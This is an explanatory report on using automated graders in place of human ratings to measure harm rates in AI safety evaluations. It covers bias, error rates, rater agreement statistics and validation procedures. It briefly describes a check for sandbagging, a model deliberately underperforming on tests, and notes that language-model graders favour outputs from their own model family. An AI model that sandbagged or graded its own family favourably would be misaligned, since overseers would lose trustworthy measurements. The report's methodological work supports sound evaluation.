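# Using automated graders in place of human ratings when monitoring AI safety evaluations

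## Why safety evaluations use automated graders, and what can go wrong

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system gives harmful responses. The evaluator collects a set of prompts, many of them requests that the system should decline, and records the system's response to each. A grader then labels each response harmful or harmless using a rubric, a written rule for what counts as harmful. The evaluation estimates the harm rate, which is the share of responses that human raters would call harmful under that rubric.

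Developers publish the rate of harmful responses under several names, and often report the harmless share instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a "harmless response rate" over prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The rate is 94.67% for the model alone and 99.53% for the same model on Anthropic's chat site, where it runs with standing safety instructions, so 5.33% and 0.47% of responses were harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate". Papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to make it misbehave, report an attack success rate. Any such figure depends on the prompts used. OpenAI built its set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

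The label has to come from people, at least in principle, because harm is a judgement about context and consequences. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is asked for fake news and responds with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that the story is false. A program that searches for refusal phrases finds none and counts the response as a successful attack. A person may see that the joke could not plausibly hurt anyone. Human raters also make mistakes, and may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. But the rubric is an attempt to write down a human judgement, so a careful human rating is the closest the evaluator has to a right answer.

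### Volume, cost and repetition

*LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes human grading as expensive and time-consuming, and attributes the move to automation to the growing volume of evaluations. One dataset in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a public collection of safety benchmarks, holds 38,961 red-team attacks. If a rater needs two minutes per response (an assumption), a single pass takes about 1,300 hours. One pass is rarely enough, because evaluators repeat the test for each new model version, or each week, and each repetition is a round. OpenAI, for example, continues to monitor its safety categories after a model's launch.

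So most responses go to an automated grader, a program that scores them. The grader may be a keyword rule, a trained classifier or a language model with the rubric in its prompt. Many papers call it a "judge" or an "autograder". It costs very little. For one scan, *When Scanners Lie* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming tools, reports a cost of $14.38 for generating the target model's responses, plus $5.25 for "dynamic evaluation" with Grok-4.1.

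Organisations have adopted automated graders faster than they have checked them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on how organisations monitor their AI systems after release. It found that language-model grading was well established for safety, and that human annotations were used comparatively little as a signal. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation of it. Many of those are vendors' web pages, so the count reflects only what is published and may understate what careful teams do in private. Some practitioners already distrust their graders. One of the red-teamers whom Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* complained that scores can vary for the same prompt.

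### The running example

Suppose a grader scores 21,000 responses from one system. The evaluator draws 1,000 of them at random and has people rate those as well. This human-rated sample falls into four groups.

| | Grader flags | Grader does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rate harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| People rate harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Nobody has rated the other 20,000. Among them the grader flags 1,600, a flag rate of 8.0%.

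Two ratios describe the grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of responses rated harmful by people that the grader flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of responses rated harmless that the grader leaves unflagged, here 912 of 950, or 96%. Although both ratios look high, only 40 of the 78 flags are right. Harmless responses outnumber harmful ones nineteen to one, so a 4% error rate among them produces 38 false flags, nearly as many as the 40 correct ones.

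### A precise figure and a correct one

An evaluator who had only the grader would report a flag rate of 8.0%, probably with an error bar. The error bar reflects how much the flag rate would vary if the evaluator repeated the exercise with fresh responses. The variance is the average squared distance of those repeated results from their own average, and the standard error is its square root, which has the same units as the rate. For a share p of n independent responses, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.08 and n = 20,000, that is 0.0019, or 0.19 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 7.6% to 8.4%. About 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value, provided that the estimates centre on it.

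In the human-rated sample, 50 of 1,000 responses (5.0%) are harmful, with a standard error of 0.69 points and an interval from 3.6% to 6.4%. The two intervals do not overlap. The three-point gap is more than four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

The figures differ because of bias, the distance between the average of an estimate over many repetitions and the true value. The standard error doesn't reflect bias, because its formula uses only the flag rate and the number of responses, not whether the flags are right. If the grader scored two million responses at the same flag rate, the standard error would shrink to 0.019 points and the interval would run from 7.96% to 8.04%, which is still about three points too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that existing methods for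 putting error bars on benchmark scores assume that the grader's labels are correct.

Evaluators understandably favor the misleadingly narrow interval. Getting a standard error of 0.19 points from human ratings alone would require people to rate about 13,000 responses. The accurate interval from 1,000 ratings is wide, and next to the narrow one in a table, it looks like the result of less careful work.

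The direction of the bias follows from a short piece of algebra that Lee and colleagues set out for the share of correct answers and that works the same way for harmful ones. If the harm rate is h, the grader will on average flag

sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h).

At h = 5%, the first term contributes 4.0 percentage points and the second 3.8, which add up to the 7.8% flag rate in the human-rated sample. At h = 1%, the flag rate is 4.8%, and it would still be 4% for a system that never gave a harmful response. For this grader, the two kinds of error cancel only when the harm rate is about 17%. The flag rate overstates harm rates below that level and understates those above it.

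Harm rates in many safety evaluations are far below that point. On a system with a harm rate of 0.47%, like the remainder in Anthropic's figure for its chat site, the grader in the example would flag about 4.4% of responses, and roughly nine in ten of those flags would be false alarms. The flag rate also understates progress. If a system improved from 5% harmful responses to 1%, its flag rate would fall only from 7.8% to 4.8%.

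Even random grading errors can distort the measured harm rate. If 5% of responses were harmful, a grader that mislabelled one response in twenty at random, harmful or harmless alike, would flag 9.5%, because there are many more harmless responses to mislabel. Real graders also have biases. UK AISI cites studies in which language-model graders favour outputs from their own model family, longer outputs, and outputs in a particular style or with certain keywords.

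A grader that exaggerates harm can still make a defence look better than it is, if the defence changes how often the grader errs. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a defence for models that take spoken input, people labelled 500 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader flagged 43 responses that people called safe and missed 3 that people called unsafe. The paper calls this a systematic conservative bias, treats its attack success rates as upper bounds and concludes that it has, if anything, understated how well the defence works. That conclusion is fair as long as the grader errs at the same rates with and without the defence. But the paper traces the false flags to surface cues of topic, and a defence changes how the model phrases its refusals, so the error rates may differ.

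Other graders err in the opposite direction. Wan and colleagues ran eight graders on the same 1,040 responses, 48 of which the paper's first author had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 3 of the 48 and wrongly flagged 20 others. The classifier from HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark, missed 21 and wrongly flagged 6. On the half of the responses that came from the model Llama-3, the HarmBench classifier gave an attack success rate of 1.9% and OpenAI's Moderation classifier gave 7.7%, compared with 5.0% from the human labels. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that one annotator's labels are a weak reference, but the fourfold difference between the two classifiers' rates does not depend on those labels.

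Over the whole set, the Moderation classifier missed 35 of the 48 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 45 others, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs. It flagged 58 responses in total, which is closer to the labelled 48 than Llama Guard 3's 65, but only 13 of the 58 flags were correct. A flag rate can be close to the harm rate because large numbers of missed harmful responses and false flags happen to offset each other, and they may not do so on the next set of responses.

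### Replacing, supplementing and choosing

How much all this matters depends on what the evaluator does with the scores. Three uses are common, and organisations often mix them.

Some evaluations replace human ratings with a grader and publish its flag rate or average score as the result. eWeek reports that OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, a public page of test results, scores responses with an autograder. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that a Claude grader scores the responses to 1,350 pairs of politically opposed prompts. In such evaluations, any bias in the grader also biases the result. Readers cannot detect this bias from the grader's output alone, so they have to rely on an earlier comparison with human ratings and assume that the grader still makes the same errors it made then.

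The grader may instead supplement human ratings. People rate a small sample, the grader scores everything, and the evaluator uses the sample to correct the grader's results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses this arrangement and warns that treating the grader's labels as truth can substantially distort failure rates. In the running example, which has the same design, the 1,000 human ratings give an estimate without the grader's bias, and the 20,000 further scores can reduce its variance through methods such as prediction-powered inference (PPI). PPI adjusts the grader's average by the errors the grader made on the human-rated sample.

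The grader may instead choose which responses people see. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic describes a check for sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance on a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher followed up by hand on those with any sandbagging score above zero or a "concerning" score of at least 3 out of 10. This is a sensible use of a researcher's time and a good way to find examples, but it can undercount them. If people in the running example read only the 1,600 flagged responses, they would find roughly 820 harmful ones, assuming the proportions in the table hold. They would miss about 200 more among the 18,400 unflagged responses, so their count would be a fifth too low even though all their verdicts were correct. They could not detect this from the flagged responses alone, because an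 evaluator can learn a grader's sensitivity only from human ratings that include unflagged responses.

### The order of the work

An evaluator who wants a harm rate but can collect only a limited number of human ratings should usually aim to supplement those ratings with an automated grader. The evaluator first settles the rubric and the raters, because the grader's sensitivity and specificity can only be defined by comparison with human ratings. The evaluator then tests the grader against those ratings and uses the measured errors to correct its flag rate. Working through the correction shows where the remaining uncertainty comes from, which helps the evaluator decide which responses to send to people and how many. The evaluator can then track the corrected rate from round to round. Each round also needs a check of the link, the statistical relation between the grader's score and the human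 rating of the same response, because a new model version can change it and make the earlier correction wrong. The final report should give the corrected rate with its interval, the number of human ratings behind it, and the raw flag rate.

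## Setting the human rating that the grader must match

The harm rate depends on who the raters are, what they are asked and how the evaluator combines their answers. Changing any of these changes the rate that the automated grader has to reproduce, even if the system under test stays the same.

### The rubric and its threshold

A rubric needs a threshold, the point at which a response becomes bad enough to count. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a case at UK AISI where an automated grader and human experts applied the same threshold differently. Researchers asked models for step-by-step laboratory instructions, such as how to genetically modify a petunia. The grader scored each answer from 0 to 10 and counted 5 or more as feasible. Experts then graded a small sample of the answers that had passed and downgraded more than 70% of that sample.

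The disagreement often came from a line in the rubric that required the answer to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene. The grader tended to accept a generic one. The experts had followed the rubric closely, so personal taste doesn't explain the gap. Pencharz and colleagues suggested either dropping the requirement, if the experts agree that it is unnecessary, or stating in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong. Either change would affect how many answers count as feasible. Because the experts saw only answers the grader had passed, they could catch it being too lenient but not too strict.

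Calculating a harm rate requires a yes-or-no judgment of whether each response is harmful. Raters can also grade severity, but it is safer to ask for that grade separately than to derive the yes or no from a ten-point score, because raters use such scales differently. A rater who habitually scores one point lower than the others will put some responses below the threshold for harm that the others would put above it.

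### Experts, crowds and votes

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured how much people disagree about the safety of AI conversations. They had 123 raters in the United States, recruited for a mix of age, gender and ethnicity, each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rating implausibly fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

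Each conversation also had a label from an in-house safety expert, which a pool of five experts then verified. The expert label and the crowd's majority vote differed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% only the expert said "unsafe", and in 4% only the crowd did, so the experts' rate of "unsafe" labels was 26 percentage points higher than the crowd's. More crowd ratings would not close that gap, because each conversation already had 104, enough that chance has little effect on the majority vote. The experts define the company's rating guidelines, so they may have applied a policy that the crowd knew less well, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from that and how much from better judgement.

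Experts should judge whether a laboratory protocol would work, and members of a group should at least help judge whether a remark demeans that group. The evaluator should choose the raters before seeing any results and describe them next to the harm rate.

The rule for combining ratings matters as much. If a third of raters called every conversation unsafe and the rest called every conversation safe, the average rating would give a harm rate of 33% and the majority vote would give 0%. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rater's verdict as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 safety questions. Under this rule, a rater who wrongly answered "yes" 1% of the time, independently on each question, would mark about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe.

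### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement looks good whenever harm is rare. In the running example the grader and the raters agree on 952 of 1,000 responses, but a grader that never flagged anything would agree on 950. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreements, and p_e is the share expected if each party kept its own overall rate of harmful labels but assigned them at random. In the example, p_e = 0.05 × 0.078 + 0.95 × 0.922 = 0.880, so κ = (0.952 − 0.880) / 0.120 = 0.60, compared with 0 for the grader that never flags.

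Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for any number of raters, for missing ratings and for graded scales:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same response. D_e is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. On a yes/no question, each pair counts as 0 if the ratings match and 1 if they differ. On a graded scale, the evaluator can count a gap of six points as worse than a gap of one. For the running example, D_o = 0.048 and D_e = 0.120, so alpha is also 0.60.

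Both statistics depend on how common harm is. A grader with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a kappa of only 0.27 if the harm rate were 1%. A kappa from a pilot set with a high share of harmful responses therefore doesn't carry over to routine monitoring.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.20 among the human raters on a 300-conversation subset of DICES. Excluding "unsure" ratings, two raters picked at random would disagree on roughly 37% of the conversations, compared with 46% under random labelling.

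A low alpha doesn't show why raters disagree. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Skewed Score* with simulated marks on a ten-point scale. Alpha was below zero, even though the graders hardly differed in how they treated particular questions. The human graders gave higher marks than the automated ones throughout, and when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness, alpha rose substantially. With yes/no ratings, a quick check is to compare the share of responses each rater marks harmful. If one rater's share is consistently higher, a clearer threshold may help. If the shares match but the raters pick different responses, the cause may be carelessness or a question that people can't answer consistently.

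### When both answers are defensible

Sometimes a single rater would accept more than one label for the same item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They distinguish between the label a rater picks when forced to choose one and the set of labels the rater would accept.

Suppose raters must choose either "harmful" or "harmless", and 5% of their ratings are "harmful". If every "harmless" rating was clear-cut, raters would accept "harmful" in 5% of cases. If one in ten of the "harmless" ratings came from someone who would also have accepted "harmful", that figure rises to 14.5%. The recorded ratings are identical in both scenarios. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the full set of labels raters would accept from these forced choices, unless the task includes instructions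 for choosing when more than one label is acceptable.

Making raters choose one rating when they consider several acceptable distorts the comparison with a grader if people and graders break ties differently. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a grader chosen by its agreement with these forced choices could perform up to 31% worse than one chosen by comparing the sets of ratings that people and graders considered acceptable. In a toxicity task from an earlier version of the paper, which covered eight models, Mistral Small ranked first by acceptable sets but seventh by forced choice.

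However, the human data contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would also have accepted the other label. They varied that assumption over the range they had measured in the models. The reversals they found are a good reason to worry about forced choice, but weaker evidence of how large the problem is with real raters.

Fixing this takes little work. The evaluator adds a "maybe" option, tells raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable, and decides how "maybe" counts towards the harm rate. A cautious evaluator might publish two rates, one that counts "maybe" as harmful and one that doesn't. If forced-choice ratings already exist, the evaluator can collect both kinds of rating for 100 items, which recovered most of the loss in these experiments.

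### Errors that raters make

Other disagreements are plain mistakes. Let the true label be the one that a panel with ample time and expertise would reach under the rubric. If 5% of responses are truly harmful, and raters catch 90% of those but wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones, the human ratings give

0.90 × 5% + 0.01 × 95% = 4.50% + 0.95% = 5.45%.

An evaluator who corrects a grader to match these ratings will also get 5.45%, however good the correction is. Collecting more ratings of the same kind only narrows the interval around the wrong number. The relative error grows as systems improve. For example, at a true rate of 1%, the same raters would report 1.89%.

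Collecting several ratings per response can reduce the error. A majority vote of three raters gives 4.89%. If two people rate each response and an adjudicator who is always right settles their disagreements, the result is 4.96%, and only 2.8% of responses need a third opinion. Adjudication is usually the better choice, partly because the adjudicator can write down why the raters differed. But both calculations assume that raters make mistakes independently. If both raters believe the same confidently stated falsehood, they agree, and the response never reaches the adjudicator.

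Mistakes that the raters share with the grader are worse, because they count as successes in the comparison. Suppose one response in a hundred is harmful in a way that neither notices. With no other rater errors, a true rate of 5% becomes a human-rated 4%, and the grader's measured sensitivity is too high. If the evaluator later switches to a grader that catches these responses, its correct flags will look like false alarms and the correction will subtract them. Finding such mistakes requires a stronger reference, such as specialists with time to check sources, or planted responses whose harm is known in advance.

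Evaluators can also create shared mistakes by showing raters the grader's verdict. Suppose that raters in the running example adopted the grader's verdict in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The human-rated harm rate would rise from 5.0% to 6.4%, and the grader's sensitivity would appear to be 92% instead of 80%. Raters should not see the verdict, each other's ratings or the name of the system while they work.

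### Is agreeing as well as a second person enough?

Rater error limits the agreement that any grader can reach. Two people with the error rates above, making mistakes independently, would agree on 97.2% of responses, with a kappa of 0.73. A grader that was always right would reach a kappa of only 0.85 against one of them. It would also appear to miss 17% of harmful responses, because harmless responses that the rater wrongly marked harmful would count as misses. A reasonable standard for a grader is therefore the agreement that a second person would reach with the first.

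Two published tests check whether a grader can replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the grader with each human rater in turn, and treats replacement as justified if the grader wins against at least half of them. Omar and colleagues replace one of the three human ratings for each item with the grader's and check whether alpha falls by more than an allowed margin. In their main experiment, 71 of 201 grader-dataset pairings passed.

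The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, so it is widest where people disagree most. With a human alpha of 0.20, as on DICES, the margin allows alpha to fall by 0.08, or 40%. In simulations, a grader that answered at random began to pass once human alpha dropped below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. They also note that the test can't detect errors that the grader and the raters share.

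A grader can agree with a human rater as often as a second person does and still get the harm rate wrong. When two people have the same error rates, their disagreements run in both directions and cancel on average, so each reports a harm rate of 5.45%. A grader that flags everything the first person marked, plus another 2.8% of responses, disagrees with that person exactly as often as the second person does. Its kappa is higher, at 0.78, but it flags 8.2% of responses. An evaluator who used it in place of a person would overstate the harm rate by half, so even a grader that passes the agreement test needs correcting.

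A grader can also pass on a whole pool of raters but fail for some groups within it. Four graders, each with its best prompting method, passed on the full DICES pool. When Omar and colleagues tested the 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

### A working procedure

1. Draft the rubric with its threshold, some borderline examples, a defined "maybe" option and the rule for combining ratings.
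2. Pilot it on 100 to 200 responses, including plenty that the grader flags, so that raters meet enough harmful ones. Two people rate each response independently.
3. Calculate alpha and each rater's share of harmful labels, then read every disagreement. Decide whether it came from a slip, a gap in the rubric or a real difference of view.
4. Close the gaps and pilot again on fresh responses, because raters remember the old ones. Stop when new disagreements no longer expose missing rules. If agreement is still poor, the raters may hold different views of harm, and the evaluator should report the spread of their ratings along with the combined figure.
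5. Freeze the rubric under a version number, together with the examples, the rater instructions and the combining rule. Any later change makes a new version, and some responses then need ratings under both versions to keep the figures comparable.
6. Double-rate a random share of the main sample and send disagreements to an adjudicator. With 200 double-rated responses and the error rates above, only five or six disagreements would turn up, and the 95% interval for kappa would run from roughly 0.5 to 0.95, so report the interval too.
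7. Hide some already rated responses in later batches, unmarked. If raters now label the same responses differently, their standard may have moved, and a change in the harm rate need not come from the system.

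## Choosing a grader and testing it against human ratings

Once the rubric is frozen, the evaluator needs a program to apply it to the responses that people won't rate. Graders work in different ways, which affects their cost and the kinds of mistakes they make.

### Kinds of grader

A keyword rule, such as the refusal-phrase search that misread the joke about the Tesla, costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it only detects refusals. The 2024 benchmark StrongREJECT exposed this problem in research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Gao recounts in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates turned out to be "empty", meaning that the model didn't refuse but gave little real content either.

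A trained safety classifier is a language model that its developers have trained further on responses labelled harmful or harmless. HarmBench, also from 2024, came with one built on Meta's Llama 2. The classifier reads a request and a response and assigns probabilities to the answers "Yes" and "No", from which Gao calculates a score:

p_harm = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

The classifier flags any response that scores above 0.5. Gao ran it on a single free graphics processor, so it is cheap to use. However, it learned its threshold for harm from someone else's rubric, and the evaluator can't easily change that threshold.

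A prompted language model receives the evaluator's own rubric with each response. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) prompts DeepSeek-V3.2 to label a response harmful only if it gives usable information that materially assists the request, and not to excuse such content because of disclaimers. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, measured the cost of this kind of grading in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in ten seconds for about $0.19, whereas a person took five hours and cost $300. At the same price per item, grading the 21,000 responses in the running example would cost about $85. Neither the $0.19 nor the $85 includes the expert ratings needed to test the grader.

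Safety researchers in 2026 still use HarmBench's prompts and human ratings, but many of them grade by prompting a general model such as DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Some also use newer classifiers such as Qwen3Guard.

A panel combines the verdicts of several graders, often by majority vote, and costs as much as all of them combined. Suppose three graders each had the 80% sensitivity and 96% specificity from the running example. If they made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would raise sensitivity to 90% and specificity to 99.5%.

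Real graders share many of their mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports a test of five models on ten responses that people had labelled harmful but a grader had confidently rated safe. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss caught one, Qwen3Guard caught two and GPT-4o-mini caught none. Two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only the response that gpt-oss caught, so a majority vote of all five would have caught only that one.

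Ten responses is a small number, and some of their labels may be disputable, since the two annotators disagreed on 29 of the 200 responses in the full sample. The stronger models did help with borderline cases, which the paper's method sends to a second grader. On those cases, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 58%.

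### The test on the running example

To test a grader, the evaluator compares its verdicts with the human ratings of the same sample. The table shows the results for the running example and, as a baseline, for a grader that never flags anything. Precision is the share of flags that people confirm. Many papers call sensitivity "recall".

| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% interval | Grader that never flags |
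|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 952 / 1,000 | 95.2% | 93.7–96.4% | 95.0% |
| Sensitivity | 40 / 50 | 80% | 67–89% | 0% |
| Specificity | 912 / 950 | 96% | 94.6–97.1% | 100% |
| Precision | 40 / 78 | 51% | 40–62% | undefined |
| Kappa | (0.952 − 0.880) / 0.120 | 0.60 | about 0.49–0.71 | 0 |

The two graders agree with human ratings at nearly the same rate because harm is rare. A figure like "95% agreement with human ratings" in a safety report is hard to interpret without knowing how common harm was in the sample.

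The intervals for the four percentages come from Wilson's formula for a share p of n responses, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The simpler rule of taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate fails near 0% and 100%. For a grader that flagged all 50 harmful responses, it gives an interval of zero width, while Wilson's formula gives 93% to 100%.

Sensitivity has a wide interval because it depends only on the 50 harmful responses. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points on either side would take roughly 250 harmful responses. If 5% of responses are harmful, that means rating about 5,000 randomly chosen responses.

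The evaluator should also check whether the grader makes one type of error more often than the other. The grader wrongly flagged 38 responses and missed 10, so its flag rate in the sample is 2.8 percentage points too high. With b false flags and c misses among n responses, the standard error of this bias is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, here 0.69 points. The 95% interval for the bias is about 1.5 to 4.1 points.

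### Ranking responses and getting the rate right

As described earlier, a grader can agree well with human ratings and still give the wrong rate, and this also happens in practice. In *Reading Scene States* (2026), three annotators and GPT-4o-mini each judged 50 responses to harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human majority on 92% of them (kappa 0.78), about as often as pairs of annotators agreed with each other (90% to 94%). But the attack success rate was 80% according to the human majority and 72% according to GPT-4o-mini. Since they disagreed on only four responses, all four must have been successful attacks that GPT-4o-mini missed. The sample is too small to tell whether GPT-4o-mini tends to miss successful attacks or whether all four errors were in the same direction by chance.

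A grader that gives scores can also rank responses well without getting the rate of harmful responses right. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose every harmful response scores above 0.8 and every harmless one scores below it. The AUC is then a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would also flag every harmless response that scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

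A grader that ranks transcripts well is enough for deciding which ones a researcher should read first. Estimating a rate correctly also requires a suitable threshold. The evaluator can adjust the threshold, but needs separate human ratings for the final test, because a threshold chosen to fit one sample will usually do worse on the next.

When the aim is to compare systems, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing the grader with the highest Youden's J:

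J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

The difference in flag rate between two systems is the real difference in their harm rates multiplied by J. In the running example J is 0.76, so a four-point fall in the harm rate lowered the flag rate by only three points. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks graders in the same order as J. Unlike agreement, precision and kappa, these two measures don't change with how common harm is.

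Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 responses, of which 83 are harmful. Grader A has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 85%, and grader B has 57% and 92%. B has the higher overall agreement (90% versus 85%), but A has the higher J (0.61 versus 0.49).

However, J does not account for random noise, and A's additional false flags make its flag rate vary more from sample to sample. Dividing J by √(f(1 − f)), where f is the flag rate, corrects for this. The results are nearly equal, 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B, and B would score higher if the harm rate were 1%. Specificity therefore deserves more weight than J gives it when harm is rare.

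### Graders compared on the same human ratings

Gao ran four graders on 596 responses from HarmBench. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao used the majority label as the reference. That label was "harmful" for about 45% of the responses. Gao reported the precision and sensitivity below, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Grader | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag rate |
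|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.84 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.99 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.99 | 3% |

The attack success rate for the same responses could range from 3% to 53%, depending on the grader. The Qwen models look good if precision is the only measure, because they flag very few responses and are usually right about those.

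Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over prompted models, but the evidence is thin. Gao tested small prompted models without tuning their prompts, and acknowledges that the wording may explain part of the low sensitivity. The threshold may also have been wrong, since a model that answers "No" to most harmful responses can still score them higher than harmless ones.

The classifier had the advantage of being tested on a dataset built to validate it. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues described earlier, its sensitivity was only 56% against one annotator's labels, so figures from one dataset may not hold on another.

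The HarmBench classifier's precision of 0.835 depends on harmful responses being common. If only 5% of responses were harmful and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the classifier would flag about 20% of responses, and only a quarter of those flags would be correct.

Dev and colleagues also used HarmBench's human ratings to test whether elaborate prompting improves a grader. They summed the three raters' yes-or-no votes into a score from 0 to 3 and asked five general models to score the responses on the same scale. They measured each model's error as the average difference between its score and the human score, as a fraction of the scale.

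Giving the model the rubric in a single prompt worked best. With GPT-4.1, the error was 0.10. It rose to 0.24 when a model first split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, 0.44 when a model rewrote the rubric in more detail, and 0.47 when DSPy, a program that searches for better prompts, tuned the wording on synthetic examples. A grader that scored every response 0 would have an error of roughly 0.44, so the rewritten rubric may have stopped the grader from telling responses apart.

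The single prompt had the lowest error with all five models, although DSPy's error was within 0.02 of it for three of them. A fifth method, which checks one criterion at a time, sometimes helped smaller models on a biology benchmark with long lists of criteria.

All five general models with the single prompt also beat Prometheus, an older model trained for grading, which had an error of 0.35. Dev and colleagues attribute this to the weaker model Prometheus was built on. Together with Gao's results, this suggests that a model's strength matters at least as much as training it to grade.

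Starting with a plain rubric is sensible, but the study doesn't show how accurate an evaluator's harm rate will be. Average distance counts missed harm and false flags the same way. The reference scores and the grader's scores also measure different things. The reference scores count how many raters said yes, while the grader's rubric scores how much help the response gave. A response that gives slight but unmistakable help could get three yes votes from people and a 1 from a good grader.

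Dev and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 did at least as well as non-experts, and they recommend using automated graders to replace or supplement non-expert raters. Their comparison involved three people on each of two tasks, essays and biology answers, and didn't cover safety ratings.

### A regression that estimates the grader's bias

A grader's errors may depend on which system wrote the response or on how long the response is. An evaluator comparing how harmful two systems are has to separate these effects from a real difference. The framework in *Skewed Score*, by Dubois and colleagues at UK AISI, estimates both these effects and the real difference in one regression.

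The data have one row per rating, so a response that both a person and the grader have scored takes up two rows. For yes-or-no ratings, a simple version of the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁G + β₂S + β₃GS + β₄L + β₅GL.

Here p is the probability that the rating is "harmful", and the left side is its log-odds. G is 1 if the rating comes from the grader and 0 if it comes from a person. S is 1 for system B and 0 for system A, and L is the response's length minus the average length.

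The coefficient β₂ measures how much more often people rate B's responses harmful than A's at the same length, which is the main research question. β₁ is the grader's general tendency to flag more than people do, and β₃ is any additional tendency to flag system B's responses. If the grader and system B came from the same model family, a negative β₃ would suggest favouritism. β₄ measures how human ratings change with length, which isn't a bias, since longer responses may really do more harm. Of the two length coefficients, only β₅, the grader's additional sensitivity to length, is evidence of a problem with the grader.

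Leaving length aside, the log-odds in the running example are −2.94 for the human ratings (5.0%) and −2.47 for the grader (7.8%), so β₁ is 0.47. Suppose people also rate 5.0% of a second system's responses harmful, but the grader flags 11%. The human rates are equal, so β₂ is zero. The grader's log-odds for the second system are −2.09, so β₃ is 0.38. The evaluator would learn that the second system looks worse only because the grader treats it differently.

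Dubois and colleagues mostly work with scores from 1 to 10, which require a version of the model for ordered categories. They fit it with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each coefficient. With several graders, each grader j gets its own coefficient, drawn from a distribution that depends on whether the grader is a person or a program:

β₁ⱼ ~ Normal(μ_type, σ²_type).

The difference between the two values of μ estimates how much the ratings of automated graders as a group differ from human ratings. The estimate for a grader with few ratings relies partly on data from other graders of the same type. A full analysis also needs a term for each response, because two ratings of the same response are not independent.

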